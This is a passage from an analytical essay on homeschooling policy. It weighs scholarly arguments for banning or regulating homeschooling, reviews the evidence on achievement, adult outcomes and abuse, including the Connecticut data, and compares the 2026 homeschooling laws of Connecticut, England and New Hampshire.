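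Curren and Blokhuis then admit that many real schools fall far short of the ideal. Poor districts have much worse schools than rich ones, and standardised testing can distort what teachers do. They therefore want a review of what would serve each child best. One child might attend school full-time, another only for subjects her parents cannot teach, and a third might stay at home because the local school is dangerous. Homeschooling parents would have to register, accept home visits and private interviews with the child, and have her progress assessed. They would also have to meet curriculum requirements and send her to a public setting for civic education. Despite its title, the article supports close regulation rather than a ban.

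Gaither disputes Curren and Blokhuis's presumption about parents' competence. Experts do not agree on what makes a good teacher or how to measure it, and he doubts that most public school teachers meet the standard that Curren and Blokhuis describe. Curren and Blokhuis dislike how testing affects teaching, yet they want homeschoolers tested. Gaither would presume that parents are competent and have the child take an occasional basic test. The worry about competence seems much more reasonable for teaching chemistry to a sixteen-year-old than for teaching a six-year-old to read. But Gaither says that teenagers are less likely to be homeschooled, and that homeschooled teenagers often take outside classes or college courses.

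He also replies that American law gives children no equal right to a good education, which is a weak answer to a claim about what children are owed. It is still awkward for a state to insist that one family provide equal opportunities while its own schools differ so much.

The article's history is also doubtful. Curren and Blokhuis trace compulsory schooling to the doctrine of parens patriae and say that parents rarely challenged its limits on their authority. In a companion review for ICHER, Gaither replies that legislatures hardly ever mentioned the doctrine, and that courts more often relied on the state's "police power", its general authority to protect public welfare. Parents often challenged the laws. In 1870 the highest court in Illinois said that the state should clearly prove "gross misconduct or almost total unfitness" before limiting a parent's power over education. A prima facie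 argument depends on which arrangement seems normal and which needs defending. If Americans have always fought over that, neither side can treat its view as the obvious starting point.

### Vulnerable children and weakened schools

The law professors Fineman and Shepherd (2016) argue in *Homeschooling* for a complete ban, using vulnerability theory, which Fineman developed. She thinks liberal theory treats the independent adult as the typical citizen, whereas real people depend on others throughout their lives and can always suffer illness, accident or misfortune. Everyone is vulnerable in this sense, but some people are more resilient because they have more money, knowledge, friends or other resources to help them recover from harm and take risks.

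Nobody is born resilient; a child builds resilience in her family, community and school. Early gains lead to later ones, since a good education helps her find work, and work affects her security in old age. Fineman and Shepherd conclude that the state is responsible for the institutions in which people become resilient, and that it fails a child when it lets her parents keep her out of school, one of the most important of these institutions.

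The theory explains well why the state should care about homeschooled children, but does not show that they must attend school. Fineman and Shepherd count the family among the places where children build resilience and accept that some homeschooled children receive fine educations. For the bullied children Merry and Howell describe, school may destroy resilience faster than it builds it. The case for a ban therefore needs further support, some of which comes from economics.

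Fineman and Shepherd think that competition does not improve schools the way it usually improves grocery shops, which lose customers if they sell bad food. An educated population benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing towards it, so economists may treat education as a "public good". Parents who withdraw a child from school consider what she will gain but ignore what her classmates lose. The families with the most time and money also tend to leave first, much as healthy people may avoid buying insurance. The school then gets worse, more families leave, and voters become less willing to pay for it. A ban would force dissatisfied parents to improve the school instead of leaving.

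Fineman and Shepherd's main historical example is white families' departure from newly integrated city schools after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. The city schools then declined. But Fineman and Shepherd themselves say that most of these families chose private schools or moved to white suburbs, and only some homeschooled. The example supports restricting private schools and house moves at least as much as banning homeschooling. Since so few American children are homeschooled, homeschooling alone probably has a modest effect on public schools, except where a large share of families leave. Fineman and Shepherd cite the economist Milton Friedman on education's benefits to neighbours, but he thought these benefits justified public funding of schools, not a public monopoly.

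The argument would also justify requiring a girl who is miserable at school to stay there because her classmates benefit from her presence. That is a much greater demand than taxing her parents to pay for other people's schooling, which a state can reasonably do.

Fineman and Shepherd add that a ban would not be unusual. They list 13 countries besides Germany that prohibit homeschooling or do not legally recognise it, although one of these is the Netherlands, where some parents can get exemptions. In *Konrad*, the European Court found that the European Convention allowed the ban in German law. Fineman and Shepherd wrongly say the case held that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child made homeschooling illegal in Germany.

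### Can liberals, conservatives and democrats all object?

Most critics of homeschooling start from one view of what education is for, so anyone who rejects that view can dismiss their argument. Pavel and Cynamon (2025), in *Your home is not a school*, try to avoid this problem by arguing from three views. Liberals want education to make children autonomous, conservatives want it to form them as members of a cultural community, and democrats want it to train them as citizens. Pavel and Cynamon find reasons to doubt that homeschooling can achieve any of these aims, and conclude that each group has its own grounds for opposing it as an institutional alternative to schools.

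The liberal part of the case overlaps with Reich's argument. A liberal who accepts his reasoning can call for children to have contact with people outside the home without calling for full-time school.

Pavel and Cynamon's appeal to conservatives is more surprising, since conservatives usually defend the family. A conservative could argue that a tradition belongs to a community and not to a single household. A mother can pass on only the part of it that she knows, while a community has rituals, as well as elders and teachers who correct one another. The Amish in *Yoder* are a fairly good example, since their children learned from the whole community as well as from their parents.

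A conservative homeschooler could answer that her church and the families she shares lessons with already provide this. She might add that the local public school belongs to a different culture, and that no school of her faith is near or cheap enough. Her answer would not justify a family that sees nobody, but it weakens the argument against most other homeschooling families. Where that argument does succeed, it supports church schools more than the common school.

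For democratic theorists such as Gutmann and Macedo, by contrast, a school that shelters one culture may be nearly as bad as a home that does. So the three groups might unite against homeschooling and still disagree about where the child should go instead. This disagreement matters for a ban because a state that forbids homeschooling has to send the child somewhere else.

Someone could also oppose homeschooling without wanting to outlaw it. They could accept all three arguments and conclude only that the state should not treat teaching at home as equivalent to school, while still allowing it for a child who cannot cope in a classroom.

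### Bartholet's ban and its exceptions

In her 2020 article, Bartholet proposed a presumptive ban, which would forbid homeschooling unless parents could justify an exception. Exceptions might cover gifted young athletes or musicians, children at risk of bullying or racism, children with disabilities whose needs the local schools cannot meet, and children whose parents could show that they would teach significantly better than the public school.

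A family that won an exception would have to justify it again every year. Parents would submit a curriculum for approval. They would normally need a high school diploma to teach the lower grades and a bachelor's degree to teach the higher ones. Their children would take annual tests and attend some school classes and activities. Officials would check the parents' backgrounds and visit the home at least twice a year, without warning if they suspected a problem. Many of these rules stem from her concern about abuse, which depends on evidence that researchers dispute.

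On paper, the exceptions answer the complaint that a ban would trap children in bad or unsafe schools. They may also cover many more families than the word "ban" suggests. Many of the American parents who homeschool mainly because of a school's teaching or environment could at least apply, and under a similar rule so could many of the English families who left over a child's mental health. Bartholet's rule would work rather like the French system if officials approved most of these applications, but the exceptions would protect few children if officials refused most of them.

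Bartholet admits that many parents have legitimate reasons to homeschool, that many teach better than the available schools would, and that officials would wrongly refuse some of them under her plan. She thinks the harm to these children would be limited because most would do all right at a public school and their parents could teach them more at home. That may be true of an able child who would merely learn faster at home, but it is less true of a bullied child whose application fails, and each month of an appeal would harm her further.

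Bartholet is more consistent than the German courts about religious schools. She thinks some private schools isolate children much as some homes do, and that it would be unfair to let only parents who can afford the fees choose such isolation. She would therefore regulate private schools more strictly too, though she does not go into detail. She also notes that private school pupils at least meet several adults and other children.

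### Rights that come before the state

Human rights bodies have not generally asked states to go as far as Bartholet. In 2025 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published *Homeschooling Through a Human Rights Lens*. According to Schülpke's *UNESCO's New Report on Homeschooling Raises Important Questions*, the report does not reject homeschooling but expects states that permit it to monitor and assess the child's education. Its main demands, quoted in HSLDA's *What UNESCO Gets Wrong About Homeschooling*, are registration, inspections (often home visits) and standardised tests. The tests would check that children have covered the national curriculum and reach levels similar to public school pupils', considerably more than the basic skills Kunzman would test. The report also accepts that human rights law widely recognises parents' freedom to choose. Neither Schülpke nor HSLDA mentions any call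 for a ban.

One member of UNESCO's expert panel thinks even these demands go too far. In *United Nations Finally Recognizes Homeschooling* (The Federalist, 2025), the member calls parents' right to direct their children's education "preeminent, primordial, and prepolitical". A prepolitical right exists before any government and does not depend on one, so a state can violate it but cannot take it away. The member cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives parents a "prior right" over their children's education.

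If parents have such a right, a state may not forbid homeschooling merely because it prefers schools. But a prepolitical right can still have limits. The same article of the Declaration says that elementary education shall be compulsory. Germany's Basic Law calls upbringing a natural right, yet German courts uphold the ban. HSLDA's *Semiquincentennial Lessons for Homeschool Freedom* itself quotes the political scientist Vincent Phillip Muñoz, who holds that the moral law limits natural rights. A child's claim to an education may be just as prepolitical as her parents' claim to direct it. Fineman and Shepherd go further and describe parental rights as children's rights that parents hold in trust. The prepolitical view is therefore a stronger objection to banning homeschooling for the sake of social integration, a German concern that is mainly society's interest, than to banning it to protect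 the child.

American lawyers disagree about whether parental rights need any such foundation. Bartholet (2025), in *The Mixed Blessing/Curse of the Meyer-Pierce Legacy*, says that *Meyer* and *Pierce* helped the Supreme Court establish rights to contraception and same-sex marriage. She considers the doctrine of parental rights the curse, because the Court never created comparable rights for children. HSLDA, which opposes her, reports that in this article she does not call for a ban but still wants much tighter regulation.

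*The Enduring Vitality of Meyer and Pierce Post-Dobbs* defends *Meyer* and *Pierce* without appealing to natural law, arguing that pluralism and self-government require parents to have authority over upbringing. *Do Parental Rights Extend Beyond the Schoolhouse Door* relies on history instead. Parents who wanted to exempt a child from part of the public school curriculum won seven of the eight pre-*Meyer* state supreme court cases it examines. These wins are good evidence that judges took parents' authority seriously, but weaker evidence of a right to homeschool, since a child excused from one lesson still attends school for the others.

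Bartholet accuses the homeschooling movement of treating parental rights as absolute. HSLDA's *We Are All Homeschoolers Now* replies that the movement claims only a fundamental right, which the state may restrict for compelling reasons and in a limited way. If American courts accepted homeschooling as a fundamental right, a complete ban would probably fail, because the state would have to show that no milder law could protect children well enough.

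### Would anything less than a ban work?

Fineman and Shepherd argue that nothing short of a ban would work. They say that sending officials into homes would cost too much and voters would find it too intrusive, while telling parents what to teach might violate their freedom of speech. They cite Alberta, Canada, where an official said in 2012 that homeschools, like other schools, must not show "disrespect for differences". HSLDA accused the government of planning to control private conversations in families' homes. They conclude that if homeschoolers will not accept even modest rules, the state has to prohibit homeschooling.

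Parents who would resist an annual test would presumably resist a ban much more. Bartholet herself says that reforms like hers would require a "political and legal sea change" in the United States. Opposition to a rule does not show that it would fail once enacted.

A better objection to regulation is Bartholet's argument that officials who tried to decide whether parents expose a child to enough other views would end up judging the family's religion, which American courts would have good reason to forbid. A general ban seems to avoid this problem, but the exceptions she would allow bring much of it back, because someone would still have to decide whether a devout family's curriculum provides the essentials of a public school education.

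Bartholet's own plan contains a simpler solution, because it requires children granted exceptions to attend some classes and activities at school. If civics, sport and a school club give a homeschooled violinist enough contact with other people, they could presumably do the same for the devout twelve-year-old. Bartholet could reply that a sheltered child needs more hours at school than a violinist does. That may be true, but the state could then require more hours without requiring full-time attendance.

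Fineman and Shepherd use a calculation to argue that a ban takes little from parents. A child who attends school for seven hours a day, 180 days a year, spends 1,260 of her 5,475 waking hours there, or about 23 percent, which leaves her parents the other 77 percent. This is a fair answer to parents who fear that they could not pass on their faith, and the European Court gave the Konrads a similar one. It does not address the situation of a child who is unhappy or unsafe at school. By the same arithmetic, a part-time rule requiring two full school days a week would give a child roughly 500 hours a year of contact with other people.

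The German courts would probably still object, because they value the daily life of a school as well as its lessons. That reason favours full-time attendance. But a state that relies on it to override parents who teach well should have some evidence that part-time contact fails to integrate children, and the courts in *Konrad* did not ask for any.

Even under a ban, officials have to judge individual families, because they must decide what to do with parents who disobey. In June 2014 the Wunderlichs took their children out of school again. That August a Frankfurt appeal court gave them back the right to decide where the children lived. The judges still thought the parents were endangering the children by keeping them out of school. But only permanently removing the children from their parents would have guaranteed attendance, and the judges decided that removal would affect the children more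 than homeschooling did. They added that the ruling was not permission to homeschool, and the parents still faced a criminal complaint that could bring up to six months in prison.

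## What is known about how homeschooled children fare?

The Frankfurt judges at least had test results for the Wunderlich children. Legislators who write rules for every homeschooling family have much less evidence.

### Why the evidence is weak

Researchers can test a random sample of school pupils drawn from enrolment lists, but no complete list of American homeschoolers exists. Lubienski (2003), in *A Critical View of Home Education*, calls this perhaps the most daunting obstacle to research. Household surveys don't need a list, but they depend on parents who are willing to answer. Kunzman, in advice to journalists reproduced in Harry's *Homeschooling Research and Scholarship* (2008), put the refusal rate in the 2003 federal survey at 58 percent. He added that no study had used a representative national sample, so nobody could say whether the average homeschooler did better or worse than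 the average pupil.

Researchers have relied on volunteers to study homeschooled children, which can badly distort the results. If homeschooled children scored exactly like everyone else, their median would be at the 50th percentile. But if only the better-scoring half took part in a study, the participants' median would be at the 75th. Homeschooling would look effective even though, in this example, it made no difference.

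Real families don't sort themselves so neatly, because parents can only guess how a child will score. If children in the better-scoring half are twice as likely to take part as the others, they make up two-thirds of the participants, and the median falls between the 62nd and 63rd percentiles. That is still a large error, and researchers could not detect it from the scores alone.

Even a perfect sample would be hard to interpret, because homeschooling families differ from others before they begin. Lubienski notes that the families in the best-known studies tend to have higher incomes, more education and a parent at home, all of which help children in school too. The decision to homeschool also suggests that the parents care a lot about education and have time for it. Surveys tend to miss failures, because a family that starts homeschooling in September and sends the child back to school in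 January after it goes badly will not be among the homeschoolers a researcher contacts in May.

Researchers can't run an experiment to measure how homeschooling affects learning, because they can't assign children to be taught at home or at school. Lubienski thinks homeschooled children might learn even more at school, but they might also learn less.

### What the test scores show

*Scholastic Achievement and Demographic Characteristics of Home School Students in 1998* (Rudner 1999) reported the most influential American results. A testing service run by Bob Jones University Press had contracts to test 39,607 homeschooled pupils in spring 1998, and HSLDA designed a questionnaire for their parents. Rudner obtained usable scores and questionnaires for 20,760 children. In most grades and subjects, their median score fell between the 75th and 85th percentiles of pupils nationally.

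Volunteering alone probably does not explain such high medians, since most of them exceed the 75th percentile in the simple example. The parents also agreed to take part before they had seen the scores, so they could not withhold bad ones, although those who expected bad scores could decline to take part. But these families were unusual. About 97 percent of the parents were married, and nearly a quarter of the children had a parent who was a certified teacher. The median family income was about $52,000, compared with roughly $36,000 for American families with children two years earlier. Many parents also gave their own children the tests.

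Rudner asked for the scores of the children who had not taken part, which would have shown whether they did worse, but the testing service could not separate their scores from those of private school pupils. He warned that the study did not compare homeschooling with schools or show that homeschooling was superior, though advocates have often cited it as if it did. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Characteristics of Homeschooled Students and Their Families* describes his data as a convenience sample, a sample of people who were easy to reach.

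Brian Ray, of the National Home Education Research Institute, which supports homeschooling, found similarly high scores in a 2010 survey of 11,729 children. *The Impact of Schooling on Academic Achievement* (Martin-Chang, Gould and Meuse, 2011) reports that only 11 to 19 percent of the families approached returned the questionnaire. According to a review by the Coalition for Responsible Home Education, 59 percent of the children had always been homeschooled, compared with 17 percent of adults who were homeschooled at some point. Part of the gap arises because the children had had less time to switch to school, but Ray probably also reached many of the most committed families.

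Martin-Chang and colleagues tried to improve on this in a small study. They recruited 37 homeschooled children aged between five and ten in Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, and matched each with a public school pupil of similar age from the same area. A trained researcher gave every child the same seven tests, nearly always in the child's home. These testing conditions mattered because a 1986 dissertation they cite found no difference between homeschooled and private school children when a trained examiner tested them at home.

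The researchers had planned only to compare homeschooled children with children in school. After talking to the families, they divided the homeschoolers into 25 children whose parents often used lesson plans or a ready-made curriculum and 12 whose parents rarely or never did (the unstructured group). The table gives average scores on three of the tests, in grade levels above or below the norm for the child's grade. The figures for the unstructured group are calculated from the reported gaps between groups, and the last column is a weighted average of the two homeschooled groups.

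| Test | Public school | Structured home | Unstructured home | All homeschooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding out invented words | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Calculation | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The structured group did better than the public school pupils on all seven tests, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for family income and the mother's education. The unstructured group did worst on all seven. It had only 12 children, so the gap between it and the public school pupils could be due to chance, but on most of the tests the gap between it and the structured group was too large for chance to explain.

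The last column casts some doubt on the usual claim that homeschoolers outperform schoolchildren. As a group, the homeschooled children were far ahead at sounding out words but almost level with the others in comprehension. The study is stronger evidence that homeschooling varies than that it works. It also shows a direct sign of volunteer bias, because even the public school pupils who volunteered were more than a grade level ahead in reading.

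Legally required tests avoid part of this bias. Ray reports that Oregon for many years required all homeschooled pupils to register and take an approved test annually. The median scores the state published in 1999 were between the 71st and 80th percentiles. This is some of the best evidence in homeschooling's favour, because parents who expected a poor result could not lawfully opt out. However, the figures omit families who ignored the law and do not separate the effects of good teaching from those of a favourable home.

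Recent figures from Arkansas show a similar pattern. Families there can use state money for private school fees or homeschooling costs if the child takes a national test each year. According to Conduit News' *Arkansas Homeschoolers Beat Private School Students on EFA Test Scores* (2026), homeschoolers in the programme averaged the 63rd percentile in mathematics and the 68th in reading, compared with the 55th and 57th for its private school pupils. However, the testing requirement probably deterred parents who object to tests or have reason to fear the results.

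McCracken and Coleman (2020), who have both worked for the Coalition for Responsible Home Education, used scores that a public-private partnership in Alaska collects for its pupils, and allowed for family circumstances. Ray and Pietersma (2026), in *An Overview of Research on Homeschool Students' Academic Achievement and Test Scores*, object that these children were not truly homeschooled because they were enrolled in public programmes delivered at home. The objection has some force, because parents who accept a public programme may differ greatly from those who want nothing to do with the state. But researchers who leave these children out lose one of the few groups whose scores anyone collects.

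In several of these sources, homeschoolers seem stronger in reading than in mathematics. Rudner's tenth-graders were at the 89th percentile in reading and the 72nd in mathematics, and the Arkansas pupils show a smaller gap in the same direction. Kunzman and Gaither (2020) surveyed the English-language research and tentatively concluded that homeschooling may improve verbal skills and weaken mathematical ones. Ray and Pietersma correctly reply that a child can be better at reading than at mathematics without being worse at mathematics than she would have been at school. They also allow that parents may give mathematics less attention.

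Ray and Pietersma also report that homeschoolers did better than schoolchildren in 15 of 24 studies, all of them either peer-reviewed or based on representative samples. They do not claim to have proved that homeschooling caused the difference. A count like this gives a study of a few dozen children the same weight as one of thousands, and if many studies share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it. Still, if homeschooling left most children far behind, the Oregon scores should probably have shown some sign of it. We can learn much less from them about children whose parents never have them tested, who are the children advocates of regulation worry about.

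### What happens to homeschooled children as adults

Surveys of adults get around the lack of a register, because researchers can sample the whole adult population and ask people where they were taught. Cardus, a Christian think tank in Canada, has run several such surveys in North America. Its *Homeschooling and Young Adult Outcomes* reports that, in the 2011 results, people who had been homeschooled were less likely than others to attend college or earn a degree, and those who did attend went to less selective universities. They were also more likely to feel helpless when facing difficulties and to lack clear goals.

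Adult outcomes look better for people who were homeschooled for many years. EdChoice reports a Cardus survey that grouped adults aged 24 to 39 by how long they had been homeschooled. Those with eight or more years of homeschooling reported the fewest symptoms of anxiety and depression and were the most likely to feel optimistic and satisfied with their lives.

This doesn't show that more homeschooling caused the difference, because families tend to continue when homeschooling is going well and stop when it isn't. A child who spends one year at home may be there because she was ill or because bullies drove her out of school, and those problems may still affect her at thirty. According to the America First Policy Institute, a 2024 study by education researcher Albert Cheng used two representative surveys and found that about a quarter of people who were ever homeschooled did it for only one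 school year. An average for everyone "ever homeschooled" therefore combines people who spent nearly all their childhood at school with people who never went.

The evidence on college is mixed for similar reasons. Ray and Pietersma accept that some groups of homeschoolers complete fewer years of college than other adults, but object that one of the Cardus reports concentrates on religious homeschoolers. In a sample they call representative, about 45 percent of formerly homeschooled adults held at least a bachelor's degree. Lower college attendance does not necessarily mean the teaching failed, since some parents and children do not want college. It would matter more if a girl wanted to go but nobody had taught her enough mathematics.

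Theorists of civic education care more about whether adults who were homeschooled tolerate people they disagree with. Cheng tested this in *Does Homeschooling or Private Schooling Promote Political Intolerance?* (2014), a study of students at an evangelical Christian university. He measured tolerance as students' willingness to extend civil liberties to people whose views they opposed, which is close to what Galston wants a state to teach. Students with more years of homeschooling were more tolerant, on average, than those with more years of public school.

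The result is weak evidence against the assumption that homeschooling breeds intolerance. Everyone in the study had chosen the same kind of university, so the public school graduates were not typical. The sample could not have included homeschooled children whose parents kept them away from other people and from higher education. Cheng also could not observe how the students would have answered if they had been taught elsewhere.

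### Abuse and the Connecticut figures

In 2018 Connecticut's Child Advocate, a state official who investigates how public agencies treat children, examined pupils withdrawn from school to be homeschooled. Child Welfare Monitor's *Abusive parents are using homeschooling to avoid detection* (2018) reports the Advocate's finding that 138 of the 380 children withdrawn in six districts over three school years, or 36 percent, lived in families with at least one earlier report of abuse or neglect that the state's child-protection agency had accepted. About 11 percent came from families with four or more reports.

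The Advocate's office returned to the subject in 2025 with a larger sample. The Yankee Institute's *The State's War on Homeschooling Rests on Bad Data* reports that 5,102 children left Connecticut schools for homeschooling between July 2021 and June 2024, that 1,547 of them were aged 7 to 11, and that the office checked a random half of that age group against child-protection records. Of the children checked, 22.9 percent had an accepted report and 9.6 percent had at least one investigation that substantiated the allegation, according to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) record.

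Neither study showed that a quarter or a third of homeschooled children are at risk. An accepted report means the agency thought an allegation deserved attention, not that anyone had hurt the child. HSLDA's *Is Homeschooling a Risk Factor in Child Abuse Cases* objects that such reports range from benign to highly urgent. In the 2025 sample, officials substantiated an allegation for fewer than half of the families with an accepted report.

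The children in these studies had also just left school, so the studies miss children who were taught at home from the start. As an invented example, suppose a district has 1,000 homeschooled children, of whom 100 left school this year. If 36 of those 100 come from families with an accepted report, but only 45 of the other 900 do, the figure for all homeschoolers is 81 in 1,000, or about 8 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower. The low number among the 900 might also be misleading, because a child who doesn't go to school has no teacher there to report a bruise.

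Connecticut does not keep equivalent data on the families of public school pupils, according to CT Mirror, so nobody can say whether 22.9 percent is unusual. The Advocate's office found lower rates in a smaller group of children who had left private schools, but private school families differ from public school families in many ways. The 2025 report's random sample of half the children is a sound basis for estimating the share of withdrawn children with an accepted report, though it cannot show that homeschooling families are more dangerous than others. A group that defends homeschoolers went too far when it declared the report's figures meaningless after asking three statisticians to review them.

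Some of the reports may have contributed to the withdrawals. About 30 percent of the children in the 2025 study had been chronically absent from school. A school may report parents for a child's absences, and the parents may then withdraw the child to end the dispute. Withdrawing the child may be a way to escape attention or a sensible response to the child's misery. CT Mirror describes one girl who missed many weeks of school because Lyme disease exhausted her, and another who was bullied by other pupils for her dyslexia and whose parents bribed her with money and candy to attend. Their parents now teach both girls at home.

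In a study of torture as a form of child abuse by Barbara Knox and colleagues, 47 percent of the school-aged victims had been taken out of school under the pretext of homeschooling, according to Child Welfare Monitor. Because this is a share of a few dozen victims, not of homeschoolers, the overwhelming majority of homeschooled children could still be safe. Ray and Pietersma also note that the victims were not a representative sample. But only a few percent of American children are homeschooled, so 47 percent is hard to dismiss as coincidence. It suggests that some violent parents use homeschooling to keep a child out of sight.

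The evidence supports checking families with a serious record more than it supports suspecting everyone. Christina Ghio, the acting Child Advocate who issued the 2025 report, proposed that school districts look for past reports whenever a parent withdraws a child, but she also wanted an annual evaluation for all homeschoolers. Parents replied that the agency had failed to watch families it already knew about and should correct its mistakes first. Both complaints can be true, since a district that finds an old report can only pass it on, and the child is no safer if nobody then visits her.

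Researchers know even less about educational neglect, where parents teach a child very little but are not cruel. Ray and Pietersma say there is virtually no research on it. They mention a 2014 survey by the Coalition for Responsible Home Education in which 25 percent of respondents reported neglect, but complain that the sample was not representative. The complaint is fair, but it applies about equally to the volunteer surveys that show homeschoolers doing well.

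### Do stricter rules lead to better results?

Ray has argued for years that regulation does not affect achievement. In his 2010 survey, children scored about equally well whether their state regulated homeschooling lightly or strictly, and the Coalition for Responsible Home Education's critical review reports the same finding. Ray and Pietersma now say that no body of evidence shows that regulation improves outcomes.

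That appears to be correct, but it is weaker evidence for leaving parents alone than it seems. The families in Ray's survey used commercial testing services and then chose to answer a questionnaire. A law requiring an annual test would hardly change the behaviour of parents who already buy one. If such a law helps anyone, it will help children whose parents would otherwise never check what their children have learned, and those families are unlikely to appear in the survey.

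Regulation might help homeschooled children even if scores are the same under strict and lax laws. More than a quarter of Rudner's sample lived in Ohio, Georgia and Virginia, which he attributed to those states' testing requirements. Families who buy a test because the law requires it include many ordinary or reluctant ones, while those who buy one voluntarily are probably more committed. Equal scores could therefore mean that ordinary families under strict laws are doing as well as unusually committed families under lax ones. Regulation could also raise the average score without improving anyone's education, if it leads the weakest families to stop homeschooling or stop registering.

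The evidence on abuse is also uncertain. Robin West, a law professor, argued in 2009 that homeschooled children in unregulated states run a greater risk that abuse will go unnoticed. Ray answered that he knew of no research to support her. West's claim is plausible, but even if it is true, an annual test would not necessarily reveal an injury, particularly if a parent gives the test and mails in the answer sheet.

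A better study would measure the effects of a change in the law. A state could phase in annual assessment county by county, in random order, while testing a random sample of homeschoolers in every county to see whether children in the early counties began to outscore those in the later ones. The study would need the register that Reich wants, and it would also have to count families who left homeschooling or disappeared from the register after the new rule took effect.

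Angela Watson, the Johns Hopkins researcher, told CT Mirror that a state with no rules, such as Connecticut, would find it extremely difficult to introduce strict ones, and could instead offer homeschoolers free tests, free curriculum materials or a place on school sports teams. Many families might welcome this, and a parent who learned from a test that her son was behind in mathematics could help him. But researchers would again have results only from families who volunteered. Ghio objected that such offers would not reach parents who withdraw a child to isolate her.

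### What a fair assessment would measure

The test of basic skills that Kunzman favours is the cheapest assessment and the easiest to compare across families. It also suits homeschooled children who study history or science in a different order from the local school. Ray and Pietersma object that standardised tests were designed for schools and may not measure what homeschooling parents are trying to achieve. This objection is strong against testing a nine-year-old on the fourth-grade science syllabus but weak against testing whether she can read.

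How a test is given and scored matters more than legislators may expect. Martin-Chang and colleagues used a trained examiner because parents who give a test may help, even without meaning to. About a quarter of the children in Rudner's study were working at least one grade above the usual one for their age, so the same answers would earn them a lower percentile among students in their grade than among children their age.

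A rule that requires a child to reach the 25th percentile on a single test can be unfair to a well-taught boy with dyslexia. He may leave school at the 8th percentile in reading, reach the 20th after two years of being taught by his mother, and still fail. A gifted girl who slips from the 95th percentile to the 60th would pass without anyone looking into her decline.

Measuring progress over time deals with both cases and comes closer to what Lubienski calls the "value-added" question. It requires at least two scores, and preferably more, since a child who scores very low on a bad day will often score somewhat higher the next time, so one improvement proves little. A minimum standard is still needed, because a fifteen-year-old who has improved but still cannot read a job application needs help.

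Portfolios suit families whose work does not look like school. A parent collects essays, reading lists, photographs of projects and pages of mathematics, and an evaluator looks at them and perhaps talks with the child. This would be much fairer to an unschooled boy who has spent the winter building a boat. But the parent chooses what goes in and can correct it first, and two evaluators may disagree about the same portfolio. A short conversation with the child would make it harder to pass off a parent's work as the child's.

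Ghio's proposal would have let Connecticut families choose from approved assessment methods, including tests and portfolio reviews. Choice lightens the burden but makes results harder to compare, and parents will pick the method that makes their child look best. A state could let families choose and still require a brief reading and arithmetic check at a few ages, such as nine and thirteen. Martin-Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that children in unstructured homeschooling catch up later, so a low score at nine should probably lead to advice and another test before anything more serious.

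None of these methods measures autonomy, and Reich himself doubts that anyone can measure it in children. West fears that authoritarian parents produce "ethical servility", in which a child never matures beyond obedience, and she thinks homeschooling multiplies the risk. Ray correctly replies that she has no evidence, but nobody has evidence that homeschooling is safe in this respect either. The Cardus surveys found that homeschooled adults were more likely than graduates of most other kinds of school to regard moral and religious beliefs as absolute. But the surveys don't distinguish people who hold that view after years of reflection from people who never thought to doubt it.

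Tolerance is slightly easier to study. Cheng's questions work reasonably well for comparing groups of adults who answer anonymously and have nothing to lose. They would be useless for deciding whether one family may go on homeschooling, because a child could learn the right answers. The German aim of integration is similarly hard to assess, because an official can count the hours a girl spends with children of other faiths but can't measure whether she comes to regard them as fellow citizens.

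A legislature that requires a devout homeschooled twelve-year-old to take an outside class cannot cite a rise in her test scores as proof that the class achieved its purpose, so it must defend the requirement with the arguments about autonomy and citizenship.

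## What do the laws passed in 2026 require, and what do they leave to parents?

Legislators changed homeschooling rules in 2026 without waiting for better evidence. Connecticut tightened its rules, Parliament tightened England's, and New Hampshire abolished most of its own. The table compares the three laws.

| | Connecticut | England | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must parents tell? | The school district, on leaving public school and, for many families, every year | The local authority, within 15 days | Nobody |
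| Who can refuse? | The district, if an adult in the home is on the abuse registry or under investigation | The local authority, for some children at special schools or with a child-protection history | Nobody |
| What must parents teach? | A short list of subjects | A "suitable" education, with no list of subjects | No required subjects |
| What do the authorities test? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
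| When do the rules start? | 2027–28 and 2028–29 | No date yet | 2026 |

Although American reformers have argued for compulsory tests for decades, even the two stricter laws do without them.

### Connecticut's records check

Connecticut required very little of homeschoolers until two cases shocked the state. In February 2025 a 32-year-old man in Waterbury set fire to his home and told his rescuers that his stepmother had kept him captive since childhood. His family had taken him out of school in the fourth grade, supposedly to teach him at home. His stepmother pleaded not guilty. That October, police in New Britain found the body of a girl who had died about a year earlier, at eleven. Her mother had withdrawn her from school, saying she would homeschool her.

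Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-37 in May 2026. According to the official summary by the state's Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Concerning the Provision of Parent-Managed Learning* (2026), from the 2027–28 school year a parent who wants to withdraw a child from public school must go to the district's office in person and sign a form. If the parent plans to teach the child at home, the superintendent has two business days to check Department of Children and Families records for every adult who lives with the child. The parent may not withdraw the child if any of those adults is on the state's child abuse and neglect registry or under investigation. Within five business days of starting the check, the superintendent must tell the parent the result and, if it is a refusal, give the reason and explain how to challenge the findings.

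From 2028–29, many parents will also have to complete a form by 1 October each year stating whether their child will attend public school, attend private school or learn at home. If a form is missing, the school board must try at least three times to contact the parent, and notify the state education department if it can't. The summary mentions no penalty beyond that. Boards must also report how many children are on these forms, which will give Connecticut a partial count of its homeschoolers.

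The count will be incomplete because the Act exempts most families who start homeschooling before 2028–29. Parents must file if their child has just reached kindergarten age, if they filed a withdrawal or annual form the year before, or if they move to another district. A family that already teaches a ten-year-old at home and stays in the same district will probably never have to file.

The records check has larger gaps. It happens only once, when a child leaves public school, so parents who never enrol a child avoid it. An investigation that ended without putting anyone on the registry would not stop a withdrawal, and neither would abuse that nobody had reported. After the withdrawal, the district learns from the annual form where the child is being taught, but nobody has to see the child. The Act does not include the yearly evaluation that Ghio, the acting Child Advocate, had proposed,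 in which another adult would at least have seen some children.

The Act also leaves the curriculum unchanged. Connecticut law already required every child to learn reading, writing, spelling, English grammar, geography, arithmetic, and United States history and citizenship, including how town, state and federal governments work. Even opponents of regulation find it hard to reject a requirement to learn these facts about government, but the Act gives officials no way to find out whether a homeschooled child has learned them.

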